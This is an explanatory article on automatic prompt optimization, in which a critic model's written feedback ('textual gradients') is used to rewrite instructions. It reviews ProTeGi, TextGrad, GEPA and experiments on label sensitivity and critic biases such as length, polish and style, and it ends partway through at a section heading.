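# Critic feedback as a textual gradient, and how a critic's biases enter the instructions it helps write

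## How a critic's comments are turned into edits to an instruction

The quality of a large language model's answers (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) depends heavily on the instruction that tells it what job to do. Developers mostly write these instructions by hand, through trial and error. Automatic prompt optimization hands part of this work to software. In one branch of it, a second language model writes a criticism of the first model's mistakes, and the software uses the criticism to rewrite the instruction. Researchers call this criticism a textual gradient, a name taken from the training of neural networks, where a gradient is a list of numbers showing how each adjustable weight in the network affects the error.

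A developer can see from a score of 62% that something is wrong, and a written criticism may explain what it is. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that language is often a richer medium for learning than sparse numerical rewards. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* makes a similar case for improving prompts, source code and molecule designs. But the model that writes the criticism has its own biases, and if they enter the rewritten instruction, they can affect the response to every later input.

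### One pass through the loop

The task model follows the instruction, which is usually a system prompt, a rubric or a policy. The critic is a language model that generates criticism of an output or of the instruction. The rewriter, which many papers call the optimizer, edits the instruction to address the criticism. An acceptance test determines whether the new text replaces the old one. One language model can fill the first three roles, with a different request for each.

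An invented example shows the texts that pass between them. A company wants to sort incoming customer messages and starts with this instruction:

> Decide whether the customer's message is urgent. Answer Yes or No.

A customer writes: "My card keeps failing and check-in for my flight closes in an hour." The task model answers No. The reference label, meaning the answer that counts as correct, is Yes. The critic receives the instruction, the message, the wrong answer and the label, and returns a criticism:

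> The instruction never defines "urgent". The model probably looked for alarmed wording and missed the deadline. The instruction should also tell the model to double-check its answer.

The rewriter receives the instruction and this criticism, and produces a new instruction:

> Decide whether the customer's message is urgent. A message is urgent if it mentions a deadline within the next 24 hours, even when the tone is calm. Double-check your answer. Answer Yes or No.

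For the acceptance test, the program runs both versions on 50 other labelled messages. The old version gets 38 right and the new one gets 43, so the program keeps the new one.

The edit added two sentences to the instruction. The first responds to the error. The second would fit almost any instruction for any task, and the test can't show whether it helped, because 43 out of 50 is a score for the whole text. The remark about alarmed wording is also a conjecture, because the critic has only the texts, which don't show why the task model answered No.

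Some loops skip the acceptance test, so each new instruction immediately replaces the last, as in ordinary network training. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this naive selection in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. In what they call validated selection, the program tests one or more candidates on held-out examples and keeps the best only if it beats the current instruction.

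### ProTeGi: criticise the errors, edit, then choose

The textual gradient in this sense goes back to Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. Their method, ProTeGi, edits instructions for classification. They tested it on four yes-or-no tasks: detecting hate speech, false political statements, sarcasm in Arabic, and jailbreaks (attempts to get an AI system to break its own rules). In the main experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo filled every role.

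A round starts with a minibatch, a random draw of 64 labelled examples. The task model answers them, and the program passes its errors to the critic in groups of four, together with the current instruction. It asks the critic for four reasons why the instruction could have produced these errors. Each reason is one textual gradient. The rewriter then receives the instruction, the errors and one of the reasons, and writes a new version to fix the problem described. Pryzant and colleagues call this an edit in the "opposite semantic direction" of the criticism, by analogy with network training, where the gradient points towards greater error and the algorithm steps the other way. No setting controls the size of the edit, so the rewriter may change a word or replace the whole text.

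The two requests already bias the result. The critic must give four reasons why the instruction is at fault, whether or not four exist, although a wrong reference label or a slip by the task model could also explain an error. The rewriter then receives the criticism as established fact, introduced by the words "the problem with this prompt is that".

Each edited instruction also yields two paraphrases. One group of four errors can therefore produce four criticisms and four edits, which together with their eight paraphrases make twelve candidates. To save computation, the program keeps eight candidates per parent instruction at random and drops the rest unscored, so some criticisms are never tested.

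What remains is a search problem. ProTeGi uses beam search, which carries several candidates forward at once, in this case four, and expands each of them in the next round. Over six rounds this leaves room for an instruction that looks second-best early on and leads to something better. Scoring every candidate on all the data would be expensive, so the program treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate is a machine, and a pull means scoring that candidate on a few random examples. Under the rule known as UCB (upper confidence bound), the program next tests the candidate $p$ with the highest value of

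$$Q_t(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(p)}}$$

where $Q_t(p)$ is the candidate's estimated performance at step $t$, $N_t(p)$ is the number of evaluations it has had so far, and $c$ sets how much the search favours candidates with few trials. The first term rewards a good record and the second rewards uncertainty, so a promising candidate does not drop out after one unlucky draw.

With 25 evaluations per candidate, UCB selection reached an F1 of 0.83 on jailbreak detection, against 0.77 when the program spread the same number of evaluations evenly. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.) Across the four tasks, ProTeGi improved on the starting instruction by an average of 15.3%. It scored 3.9% higher than a baseline that only paraphrased the instruction and kept the best paraphrases. These scores suggest that much of the gain came from producing many variants and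 keeping the best, and that the criticism added a smaller part.

Some of the published examples of single steps show edits that went wrong. In one, the task model had failed to flag a message asking for child grooming techniques. The critic wrote that the instruction was "too narrowly focused on detecting jailbreak attacks", although detecting them was the instruction's purpose. The rewriter then produced an instruction to classify messages as related to child grooming, which is a different task. In another example, the starting instruction was to answer Yes if a statement was a lie. The critic reasonably commented that the instruction ignored the speaker's possible agenda. The new version mentioned the speaker's biases, but it also changed the instruction to answer Yes if the statement was true, which reverses every label. The critic's comment didn't mention labels, so the rewriter introduced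 that error. Both new instructions were candidates that had not yet gone through selection, and they show why edits need to be checked afterwards.

In ProTeGi's published pseudocode, the selection step fills the next beam only from the successors and drops the parent instruction. If every edit in a round made the instruction worse, the least harmful one would still pass to the next round.

### TextGrad: a gradient call and an update call

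Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, turned the idea into a general software library that imitates PyTorch, a standard tool for training neural networks. TextGrad can revise any text in a chain of model calls, whether an instruction, a piece of code or a molecule in written notation. For an instruction $P$, an output $y$ and an evaluation $L$, the procedure comes down to three lines:

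$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}(y, L)$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \circ \frac{\partial y}{\partial P} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\left(P, y, \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right)$$

$$P_{\text{new}} = \text{TGD.step}\left(P, \frac{\partial L}{\partial P}\right)$$

| Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| $P$ | the instruction |
| $y$ | the task model's output for a given input |
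| $L$ | the evaluation of that output, which may itself be a comment in words |
| $\partial L/\partial y$ | the criticism of the output: how it should change to earn a better evaluation |
| $\partial L/\partial P$ | the criticism of the instruction: how it should change so that outputs improve |
| $\nabla_{\text{LLM}}$ | the gradient call, a request to the critic |
| $\circ$ | a sign that one criticism feeds into the next |
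| TGD.step | the update call ("textual gradient descent"), a request to the rewriter |

TextGrad uses two language model calls to turn criticism into an edit. In the gradient call, it gives the model the instruction, the output and the criticism of the output, and asks how to improve the instruction. In the update call, it gives the model the instruction and the resulting criticism of the instruction, and asks for a new text that incorporates the criticism. This replaces the step in ordinary gradient descent that subtracts the gradient from the old value.

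The notation copies the chain rule of calculus, which finds the effect of an early quantity on a final one by multiplying the effects along the way. In TextGrad, the critic instead reads the instruction and the output side by side and writes a comment. TextGrad does no multiplication and never produces a separate text for the term $\partial y/\partial P$, the effect of the instruction on the output. Zhao, Wang and Yang (2025), in *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?*, show this difference in their version of the formula by labelling the product "Chain Rule" and the model call beneath it "Implementation". Zhou, Uehara and colleagues (2025), in *ToolGrad*, state that textual gradients are not mathematical ones, and Melcer and colleagues conclude from experiments that the analogy does not accurately explain how the methods behave.

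A mistaken criticism can also misdirect the next step, which the formula doesn't show. In the sample request that Yuksekgonul and colleagues print for the gradient call, the criticism of the output becomes the critic's new objective, so if that criticism is wrong, the critic works towards the wrong goal. The safeguards are all written instructions. The critic is told to give no feedback on a text that already works well, and the rewriter is told that feedback "may be noisy" and that it should pick out what is correct. Neither instruction adds evidence, so the rewriter must sort good advice from bad using the same conversation that the critic saw.

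TextGrad uses these same standing requests in all its applications, from arithmetic to chemistry. *metaTextGrad*, a later project that automates the design of such optimizers, notes that people design them by hand for general use, without fitting them to a task. The shared opening request is at least one reason a critic might give similar advice on different tasks.

Three further devices take their names from numerical training, and the first handles batches. In numerical training, the gradients from several examples are added into one. TextGrad instead joins the criticisms, separated by line breaks, and gives the rewriter all of them. Opposite comments don't cancel when joined, the way opposite numbers do when added, so any weighing is left to the rewriter.

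Constraints are sentences added to the rewriter's request, such as a requirement that the last line of an answer have a certain form. Yuksekgonul and colleagues observe that models follow simple constraints like this, but less reliably as the number of constraints grows.

In numerical optimization, momentum usually means blending the latest gradient with earlier ones so that the search keeps its direction. TextGrad imitates this by adding earlier versions of the text, for instance the last three, to what the rewriter sees. It doesn't add the earlier criticisms, so the rewriter has to infer what to learn from the versions alone. *Introducing MAPO* (2024) describes a variant of ProTeGi that keeps a history of the gradients. Its critic works from examples that the task model got right, whereas ProTeGi's critic works from errors.

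### Refining one answer and refining an instruction

TextGrad applies the same calls to two problems. The first, which TextGrad calls instance optimization, is revising a single answer to one question, such as a solution to a programming exercise or a physics problem. The second, prompt optimization, is revising an instruction that must work across many questions.

When a critic reviews a single answer, it often has no reference label to check the answer against. For hard science questions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked the model to look for reasons why its answer might be wrong, revised the answer three times and took a majority vote over the versions. GPT-4o's accuracy on one expert-level test rose from 51% to 55%. Because the criticism here changes the answer and not the instruction, a bad criticism affects only that answer and doesn't carry over to the next question.

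Unlike a correction to a single answer, an edit to an instruction carries over to later inputs. Advice that suits the three examples in a batch stays in the text for inputs that look nothing like them, even when the critic is no longer in use. However, instructions are usually refined before deployment with labelled examples at hand, so the edit can be tested. Zhao and colleagues report that TextGrad is still prone to overfitting after several iterations, with the instruction filling up with details of particular cases. Evidence that criticism improves or harms answers is therefore weak evidence that it does the same to instructions.

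The critic and the task model are often different models. Zhao and colleagues describe the critic as typically stronger, and in TextGrad's instruction experiments GPT-4o supplied the criticism and the edits for the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. This saves money because the expensive model is used only to improve the instruction, and the cheaper one runs afterwards. However, the cheaper model then keeps following advice from a model with different habits.

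### A counting instruction before and after

The best-known TextGrad instruction is for a simple counting task, with questions such as how many animals a person has, given a chicken, a frog and two pigs. GPT-3.5-turbo started with an instruction to answer a reasoning question, "Think step by step", and end with a line consisting of the word "Answer" and a number. TextGrad ran for 12 iterations with three training examples in each. After each iteration, it changed the instruction only if performance on a validation set had improved.

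The final text keeps the opening sentence and the answer format and adds the following.

| Phrase in the optimized instruction | Kind of addition |
|---|---|
| "List each item and its quantity" | specific to counting |
| "in a clear and consistent format", with a sample layout of item and quantity | specific layout, general adjectives |
| "Sum the values directly from the list" | specific to counting |
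| "provide a concise summation" | mostly general: a request for brevity |
| "Verify the relevance of each item to the context of the query" | borderline: useful if a list contains things that should not count |
| "handle potential errors or ambiguities in the input" | general advice |
| "Double-check the final count to ensure accuracy" | general advice with the word "count" in it |

Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. This 14.1-point gain was measured for the whole text, so the right-hand column is a judgment based on the wording and doesn't show which phrases caused the gain. Listing quantities and summing them is a real method for the task, and those two phrases may well account for most of the improvement. The rewriter also removed "Think step by step" and, in effect, replaced it with particular steps.

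TextGrad's largest gain was on counting. With the same models, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.1% on grade-school mathematics and from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words. Both models are now several generations old, so all of these figures illustrate how the method works but are little evidence of what it would add to a current system. The work was published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*, which Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite as the reference for TextGrad in their slides on *metaTextGrad*.

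### Bias, random error and three kinds of critic bias

A critic can be wrong through random error or bias, which look the same in a single comment. Random error has no pattern across cases, so the critic may ask for more detail in one case and less in another. Critic bias is an error or preference that goes in the same direction across many cases.

If we could measure how much the answer length a critic recommends exceeds what the task requires, we could write the excess for case $i$ as $b + e_i$, where $b$ is constant and $e_i$ varies around zero. Over $n$ independent cases, the average of the $e_i$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but $b$ does not change. A larger batch or a second opinion from the same critic therefore reduces random error but not bias. ProTeGi samples its critic with a setting that makes the wording vary from call to call, so its four reasons may differ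 considerably and still share a bias.

A preference is a critic's tendency to ask for some quality, such as brevity, formality or caution, beyond what the task needs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a case that illustrates this. The task model had correctly counted eight animals, but the critic asked for a shorter response, which the task didn't need, saying this would improve the "runtime" of the function that checks the answer. One such comment isn't enough to establish a preference; the same request must recur across many cases. A preference is harmless, or even useful, where the task calls for that quality.

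A blind spot is a kind of fault that the critic regularly fails to mention. The same appendix shows a task model that counts seven vegetables in a list of nine because it treats "three yams" as one item. The criticism recommends stating each quantity and verifying each step, which comes close to the fault but doesn't name it. If a critic repeatedly missed this kind of error, the instruction would never gain a rule against it. Blind spots are hard to find by reading instructions because a reader has to notice that a rule is missing.

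A phrasing habit is wording or advice that the critic gives largely regardless of the case. Advice to check one's work may be one such habit. It appears in the criticism of the vegetable count ("Verify each intermediate step"), in the final counting instruction, and in the optimized instruction for grade-school mathematics ("re-check your calculations"). This evidence is weak, because checking is sound advice for arithmetic, and because GPT-4o was both critic and rewriter in the instruction experiments, so either role could have supplied the words. A fair test would be to give the critic tasks where checking cannot help and count how often it still advises checking.

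## How much the edits depend on the evidence shown to the critic

A critic may base its advice on the errors it is shown, or mostly on general ideas about good instructions that it acquired in training. Changing the errors should change the advice in the first case but have little effect in the second. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving the critic a false reference label, or none at all, and measuring how well the finished instruction works.

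Melcer and colleagues did this on a large scale, with model calls that cost about $42,500 at list prices. They had originally taken the gradient analogy for granted, and they tried many variations of a project based on it before asking whether the analogy held.

### What the gradient hypothesis predicts

Melcer and colleagues define the gradient hypothesis as the claim that textual feedback from a language model "behaves like a gradient" and that the chain rule applies to it. If that is right, an edit should improve the evaluation on the examples that prompted it. Write $f(x; P)$ for the task model's answer to question $x$ under instruction $P$, and $y$ for the reference label. Then

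$$L(x, y, f(x; P_{\text{new}})) < L(x, y, f(x; P))$$

where "<" means that the evaluation $L$ is better by some standard, since it isn't always a number.

The label $y$ appears on both sides, so the hypothesis predicts the effect of false labels. A neural network trained on consistently false labels learns to give the false answers and does worse on correctly labelled test questions. A textual gradient computed from false labels should also produce a worse instruction. Few developers may take the analogy this literally, but a looser version also predicts some harm. If a critic diagnoses faults from cases, a correct answer marked "wrong" will lead it to find a fault that the instruction doesn't have.

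### The experiment

Claude 3.7 Sonnet filled every role. The test questions came from GPQA Diamond (198 expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (logic puzzles about who is telling the truth), and Multistep Arithmetic (problems that define their own mathematical operators). Each run started from a plain instruction such as "Answer the given multiple choice question", followed by fixed rules on where to write the answer. The loop then went through 30 training questions once, in 10 iterations of three questions each.

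Melcer and colleagues varied what the loop received.

| Condition | What the loop received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | instruction, questions, outputs, correct labels | criticised the outputs, then the instruction, then edited (three calls) |
| One-step | the same | edited directly (one call) |
| Wrong labels | the same, with false labels | three calls or one |
| No labels | instruction, questions, outputs | three calls or one |
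| "Improve" | instruction only | rewrote it for better quality and accuracy |
| "Rewrite" | instruction only | rephrased it without changing the meaning |

To make a false label, the program used the next answer option in GPQA, generated a random answer in Web of Lies, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the correct answer in Multistep Arithmetic. Each false label stayed the same throughout, so a loop that learned from labels could have learned the errors.

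Each condition had 30 trials without an acceptance test and 5 with one. In those 5, the program generated three candidates per batch and tested them on 50 further questions. There were only 5 because these trials used so many tokens.

### What changed when the evidence changed

The table gives p-values for test accuracy in the trials without an acceptance test. Conditions with feedback used the three-call version. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in the direction named, if the two conditions really performed alike. The thresholds are stricter than the usual 0.05 because each dataset had several comparisons.

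| Comparison | GPQA | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels beat wrong labels | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.0125 |
| Correct labels beat no labels | 0.95 | below 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.0125 |
| "Improve" beats the starting instruction | 0.00001 | 0.9995 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| "Rewrite" beats the starting instruction | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.025 |
| Correct labels beat "improve" | 0.0045 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.025 |

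Wrong labels did not significantly reduce accuracy on any dataset, including in the one-step version and the trials with an acceptance test. Accuracy was slightly higher with correct labels in all three cells of the first row, but in the one-step version it was higher with wrong labels on two of the three datasets. Much longer runs with false labels also did not increase the task model's agreement with those labels.

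Missing labels did hurt, but only on Web of Lies and only without an acceptance test (p = 0.0022 for the one-step version). Oddly, a false answer did less damage than no answer. Melcer and colleagues think the loop mostly supplies general advice, such as to reason step by step, avoid concluding "unknown", or be concise enough to stay within the length limit. That would fit this result, because the critic can infer even from a made-up answer that the task model got the puzzle wrong, and may also infer that a definite answer exists. Without a label, the critic has to decide whether "unknown" was a mistake.

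In the "improve" condition, the model saw no data and was asked only to make the instruction better. Its edits raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic, both with and without an acceptance test. The p-value of 0.9995 on Web of Lies comes from a one-sided test for improvement, so it means that the "improved" instruction scored lower than the plain one. Rephrasing alone did not improve accuracy on any dataset, so the gains in the "improve" condition came from added content rather than new wording.

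Melcer and colleagues report that feedback from actual cases still beat data-free improvement on Web of Lies without an acceptance test and on Multistep Arithmetic with and without one. Their appendix also gives p = 0.0045 for GPQA without an acceptance test, which is below their threshold, although they don't count it in the main text. Together with the wrong-label result, this suggests that giving the critic the questions and the task model's attempts helps, and that correct labels matter much less.

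The gradient-like chain of three calls performed about as well as a single request for a better instruction. The chain did better on Web of Lies without an acceptance test (p = 0.0037). The single request may have been better on Multistep Arithmetic, but the difference narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.030 against 0.025).

### A trained critic in place of the label

In a further variant, the loop that edits the task model's instruction uses a critic's evaluations of the outputs instead of reference labels. A second loop compares these evaluations with ones based on the labels and edits the critic's own instruction accordingly, so the labels affect the task model's instruction only through the critic. One version of the critic gives a right-or-wrong verdict, and the other gives a score from 0 to 100.

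False labels again caused no significant loss in any of the 12 comparisons. The closest to significance was the scoring critic on GPQA without an acceptance test (p = 0.026 against a threshold of 0.0125). Replacing the label with a critic made a significant difference in one of 24 comparisons. On Web of Lies without an acceptance test, the scoring critic led to lower accuracy than direct labels (p = 0.0010). With an acceptance test, the same critic may have led to higher accuracy than direct labels (p = 0.0079 against a threshold of 0.00625), and in the best of those runs much of the gain came from a mistaken rule against answering "unknown".

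### From equal scores to similar instructions

Melcer and colleagues compared test accuracy, and two quite different instructions can score alike. Similar accuracy is therefore not enough to conclude that true and false evidence lead to much the same instruction, and that the content must come from what the models already contain. Someone would have to compare the instructions themselves to support that conclusion.

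Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the criticisms in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* In their experiment on false errors, GPT-4 was the critic and rewriter, and Llama-2-70B-chat was the task model. They replaced the task model's answers with flipped ones and drew "errors" from the altered set, so the critic was explaining mistakes the task model hadn't made. The resulting instructions scored about as well as those based on real errors on three of four tasks, and slightly worse on the fourth, counting objects.

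Ma and colleagues then used GPT-4 to group the criticisms that raised the same issue. The critic produced similar criticisms whatever errors it saw, and repeated itself from one step to the next. Ma and colleagues suggest that its prior knowledge of the task biased it. Unlike Melcer and colleagues, they provide evidence about the criticisms themselves, but this evidence also has weaknesses. The models are old, a language model did the grouping, and for the main comparison of methods, Ma and colleagues ran each method three times and showed the best trend.

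So there is a reasonable argument that much of a refined instruction comes from the models' general ideas about the task. This matters for critic bias because a preference or phrasing habit would enter through content that doesn't depend on the cases the critic was shown. The argument has several gaps, though.

Statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists, limits what the experiment can show. For a large effect (a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between conditions), each wrong-label comparison had a power of 0.79 without an acceptance test. With an acceptance test, the power was 0.12, so the comparison would miss a large loss 88% of the time. Melcer and colleagues also report a combined power of 0.96 per dataset, which is the chance that at least one of four comparisons would detect an effect present in all of them. Nearly all of that power comes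 from the two comparisons without an acceptance test. A large loss from wrong labels is therefore unlikely in loops that skip the acceptance test, though a moderate loss is possible, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about loops that include one. Melcer and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed smaller effects, and that results may differ with other models, starting instructions and requests to the rewriter.

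A critic given a false label also still has most of the evidence, including the real question and the task model's real reasoning. In Multistep Arithmetic, a label that is off by a few units makes the task model's answer look like a calculation slip, and the natural advice is to check the calculation, as it would be for a real slip. A strong critic may also work out the answer itself and largely ignore the label. This insensitivity to labels would be an advantage, since real datasets contain labelling errors and the critic wouldn't pass them on.

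### Tasks where general advice is enough

The choice of tasks may matter most. Careful step-by-step work helps on logic puzzles and arithmetic, so a model that recommends it without looking at any errors will often be right.

More recent work shows how readily optimizers arrive at this advice. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), a preregistered study, started from an instruction to output only a JSON object (a structured data format) for questions that need facts from several documents. GEPA, TextGrad and MIPROv2 each produced instructions that scored higher and led the task model to reason aloud first, even though they still said to output only JSON. With a generous length limit, reasoning preceded the object in 38.9% of outputs for GEPA, 25.7% for TextGrad and 62.2% for MIPROv2, compared with 2.7% for the starting instruction.

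MIPROv2 had the highest share, even though it chooses instructions and worked examples by their scores, without a written criticism of the errors, so this habit can arise without a critic. Reasoning aloud probably does help on such questions, and any method that keeps what scores well would keep it. But it causes problems when outputs must be short. With a limit of 200 tokens, a program couldn't extract an answer from 47.0% of outputs under MIPROv2's instructions and 27.5% under GEPA's, compared with 0.7% at the start.

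*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) shows that such gains don't always come from format advice. Its largest gain went to a model called Flash Lite, whose best instructions were about 78% examples and 22% chess guidance, with no added formatting rules. This doesn't show that the optimizer learned the chess guidance from errors, because advice such as looking at forcing moves first is in any chess primer and will have been in the model's training data.

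### Where better evidence helps

GEPA, the optimizer by Agrawal and colleagues, is based on the opposite assumption, that evidence matters and most loops discard too much of it. For instance, a program that tests code produces error messages before it reduces the result to a score of 0. GEPA's feedback function returns those messages along with the score. A language model then reads the instruction, the record of the run, the score and the feedback, and proposes a revised instruction.

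With GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model, GEPA raised the average score over six tasks by 12.2 points, compared with 6.1 for TextGrad and 5.6 for MIPROv2. But GEPA differs from these methods in more than its feedback. It also has its own rule for choosing which instruction to revise next, and keeps any candidate that does best on at least one example. Agrawal and colleagues changed only this rule in a comparison on four tasks with Qwen3 8B. The gain was 12.4 points with GEPA's rule and 6.1 when the program always revised the top-scoring instruction. About half of the improvement therefore depended on selection, so we can't tell from GEPA's lead over other optimizers how much the richer feedback contributed.

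The instructions GEPA wrote are better evidence on this point. One began as a single line asking for a search query, given a question and a summary of the documents already found. The finished version explains that the first search often covers only one entity and that the missing document tends to concern something broader. It adds that if the summary describes a small civil parish and the question asks about the wider region, the query should target the region, for example "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". That example almost certainly comes from a training case, since general ideas about good instructions would be unlikely to produce it. The same instruction also asks for a "clear, concise question or keyword phrase", which would suit nearly any search task.

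Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of feedback more cleanly in *optimize_anything*, a later system from the GEPA project. They refined an instruction for analysing facility support requests twice, once showing the rewriter a separate score for each aspect of the output and once showing it only the total. The final test score was 86.32 with separate scores and 82.5 with only the total. The version with separate scores reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 runs of the task, while the other needed about 600. The extra evidence was numerical, so the result supports more detailed evaluation in general but provides little evidence about criticism in words.

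The gap was wider for CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The loop refined an instruction for writing the kernels, and the feedback included compiler errors with line numbers, failed tests and excerpts from the technical documentation. With this feedback, 32.3% of the kernels ran at least 1.1 times as fast as the standard version, compared with 12.9% with scores alone. When the system worked on many kernels together, the figures were 40% with the feedback and 0% with scores alone.

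*MoMHa* (2026) tested three kinds of feedback for refining a harness, the code and instructions that surround a language model. On a synthetic text-classification task, the best accuracy was 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with the full record of each run. The proposed explanation is that a summary hides which call in a chain went wrong. If so, giving the rewriter a critic's description instead of the raw record can be worse than giving it only scores.

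Which cases the critic sees seems to have only a small effect. *AdaGEPA* (2026) replaced one example in each of GEPA's batches on a dialogue task. It reports that a random replacement barely changed the gain over the run (+0.03 points), and that a targeted replacement did about one point better than a random one. Most of each batch stayed the same, so a larger change might have had a larger effect.

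### False evidence about things the model cannot know

Most of these studies compare more evidence with less. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) also compared true feedback with false, but for molecules, which are outputs, not instructions. A language model proposed drug-like molecules for six protein targets, and the feedback described each molecule's chemical properties, simulated fit to the protein and similarity to known compounds. To make the feedback false, the program shuffled it between molecules.

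| Feedback | Average score over six targets (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| True feedback | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None: many independent attempts, best one kept | 8.13 |
| Shuffled feedback | 7.81 |

True feedback beat shuffled feedback on every target, so the correctness of the evidence mattered a great deal here. Lee and colleagues also conclude that shuffled feedback is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weaker. Shuffled feedback did worse than no feedback on three targets and better on the other three, and nearly all of the average deficit comes from a single protein. Results with partly shuffled feedback were also uneven. On two of three targets, the score was higher with half of the feedback shuffled than with a quarter.

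I think the contrast with Melcer and colleagues comes from the models' prior knowledge. A language model can already give plenty of general advice on logic puzzles and can often check the answer itself, so it loses little useful information when a label is false.

A model can't guess how a new molecule will fit a protein or why a compiler rejected a line of code, so in these cases the feedback gives it information it lacks. No one has yet tested this directly by giving false compiler errors or false private rules to a loop that refines instructions.

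*Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) provides the closest test on instructions, using dialogue systems and flipping 20%, 40% and 60% of the external verdicts on whether a conversation had succeeded. The critic also commented on individual turns without seeing those verdicts, and its comments partly made up for the false verdicts. Because the comments come from the critic's own reading of the conversation, they protect the instruction from false verdicts, but the verdicts also can't correct them when that reading is biased.

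## The systematic errors a critic brings

Researchers know much more about bias in language models' scores than in their written criticism. Scores are easy to test for bias, because a researcher can change one irrelevant feature of an answer, such as its length, and see whether the score changes. Written criticism is harder to test, because it can go wrong in what it mentions, omits or puts first, and someone has to classify hundreds of comments to find a pattern. The studies of written criticism below all concern reviews of academic papers.

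A textual-gradient loop passes on the critic's written comments, so a bias found in its scores matters here only if it also shapes those comments. It plausibly does, since the same model often both scores and comments, but this is an assumption. Except where a study tested instructions, the edits described below are predictions of what each error would tend to cause, and nobody has counted them in finished instructions.

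### Length and polish

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured how twelve irrelevant cues affect 18 judges. They started from pairs of answers that people had ranked. For cues of style, a language model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer gained the cue and the better one lost it, and a second model checked that the better answer was still better. The measure is

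$$\text{bias sensitivity} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly before the change and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs ranked correctly before the change}}$$

Pairs the judge got wrong from the start don't count, which helps separate bias from an inability to tell good answers from bad ones. The table gives bias sensitivity in per cent for five general-purpose models, followed by the number of verdicts that changed in each direction across all twelve cues.

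| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Confident tone | All twelve cues | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 35.2 | 1,087 | 118 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 10.2 | 384 | 291 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 444 | 222 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 476 | 273 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 437 | 340 |

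The last two columns suggest that the percentages overstate the bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones, but it also changed 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, against the direction of the cue, so some of its 10.2% is probably instability. Its accuracy over all 4,504 pairs fell by only about 2 points, compared with about 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Models trained specifically as judges were no less biased, with a bias sensitivity of 42.4% for Prometheus-7B and 38.5% for Auto-J-13B. None of the 18 judges is newer than 2025, so current models may do better.

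A critic with these preferences would ask for fuller explanations, headings and firmer statements. In the message-sorting example, adding "Explain your answer in detail" could break a program that expects Yes or No. A preference for concrete detail, another of the twelve cues, could add a demand for exact figures that the task model would have to invent. But a critic's feedback may not follow these preferences. TextGrad's critic asked for a shorter answer to the question about animals, while a judge's preference for length would suggest asking for a longer one.

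Polish can also hide a serious fault from a critic. The clearest examples come from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report by one engineer who spent months running loops that rewrite instructions for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. It covers ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases, most with fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from a single run. All the models belong to one proprietary family, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the systems are internal. Wahi collected the failures while pursuing other goals, so the examples show that an error happens but not how often.

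In one example, a backend service reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which eventually crashes the program. The judge rated its robustness 4 out of 5 and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. In another, a user-interface component opened event subscriptions and never closed them, so memory filled up there too. The judge gave it 4 overall and the expert gave it 2. A critic that read code this way would remark on names and comments, and the instruction for writing code would gain style rules but none about releasing memory.

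### Text in the critic's own style

*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that language models acting as reviewers gave inflated scores to papers with the stylistic features of model-written text. They also tended to undervalue papers about bias, risks and limitations, and to give higher scores to papers that framed similar topics positively. Both findings concern only the scores given to papers. Part of the models' preference may be justified, because human evaluators also judged that papers improved after revisions guided by the models' reviews.

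In a refinement loop, a critic with this preference would tend to call a person's wording unclear, and the rewriter would replace it with phrasing closer to its own. Melcer and colleagues found that rephrasing alone did not improve accuracy, so many of these edits would be wasted, and those that changed deliberate wording would do harm. For example, a lawyer who writes "shall" in one clause and "may" in the next does so for a reason, and a smoother version could lose the distinction.

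The bias against negative framing could do more damage, although this is more speculative. Many instructions consist largely of prohibitions, and a critic that favors a positive tone might suggest replacing "Never recommend a dose" with "Offer helpful general information about medicines". The replacement reads better, but it removes the prohibition. The preference for familiar text may also grow as a model repeatedly revises its own work.

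### Severity in the wrong order

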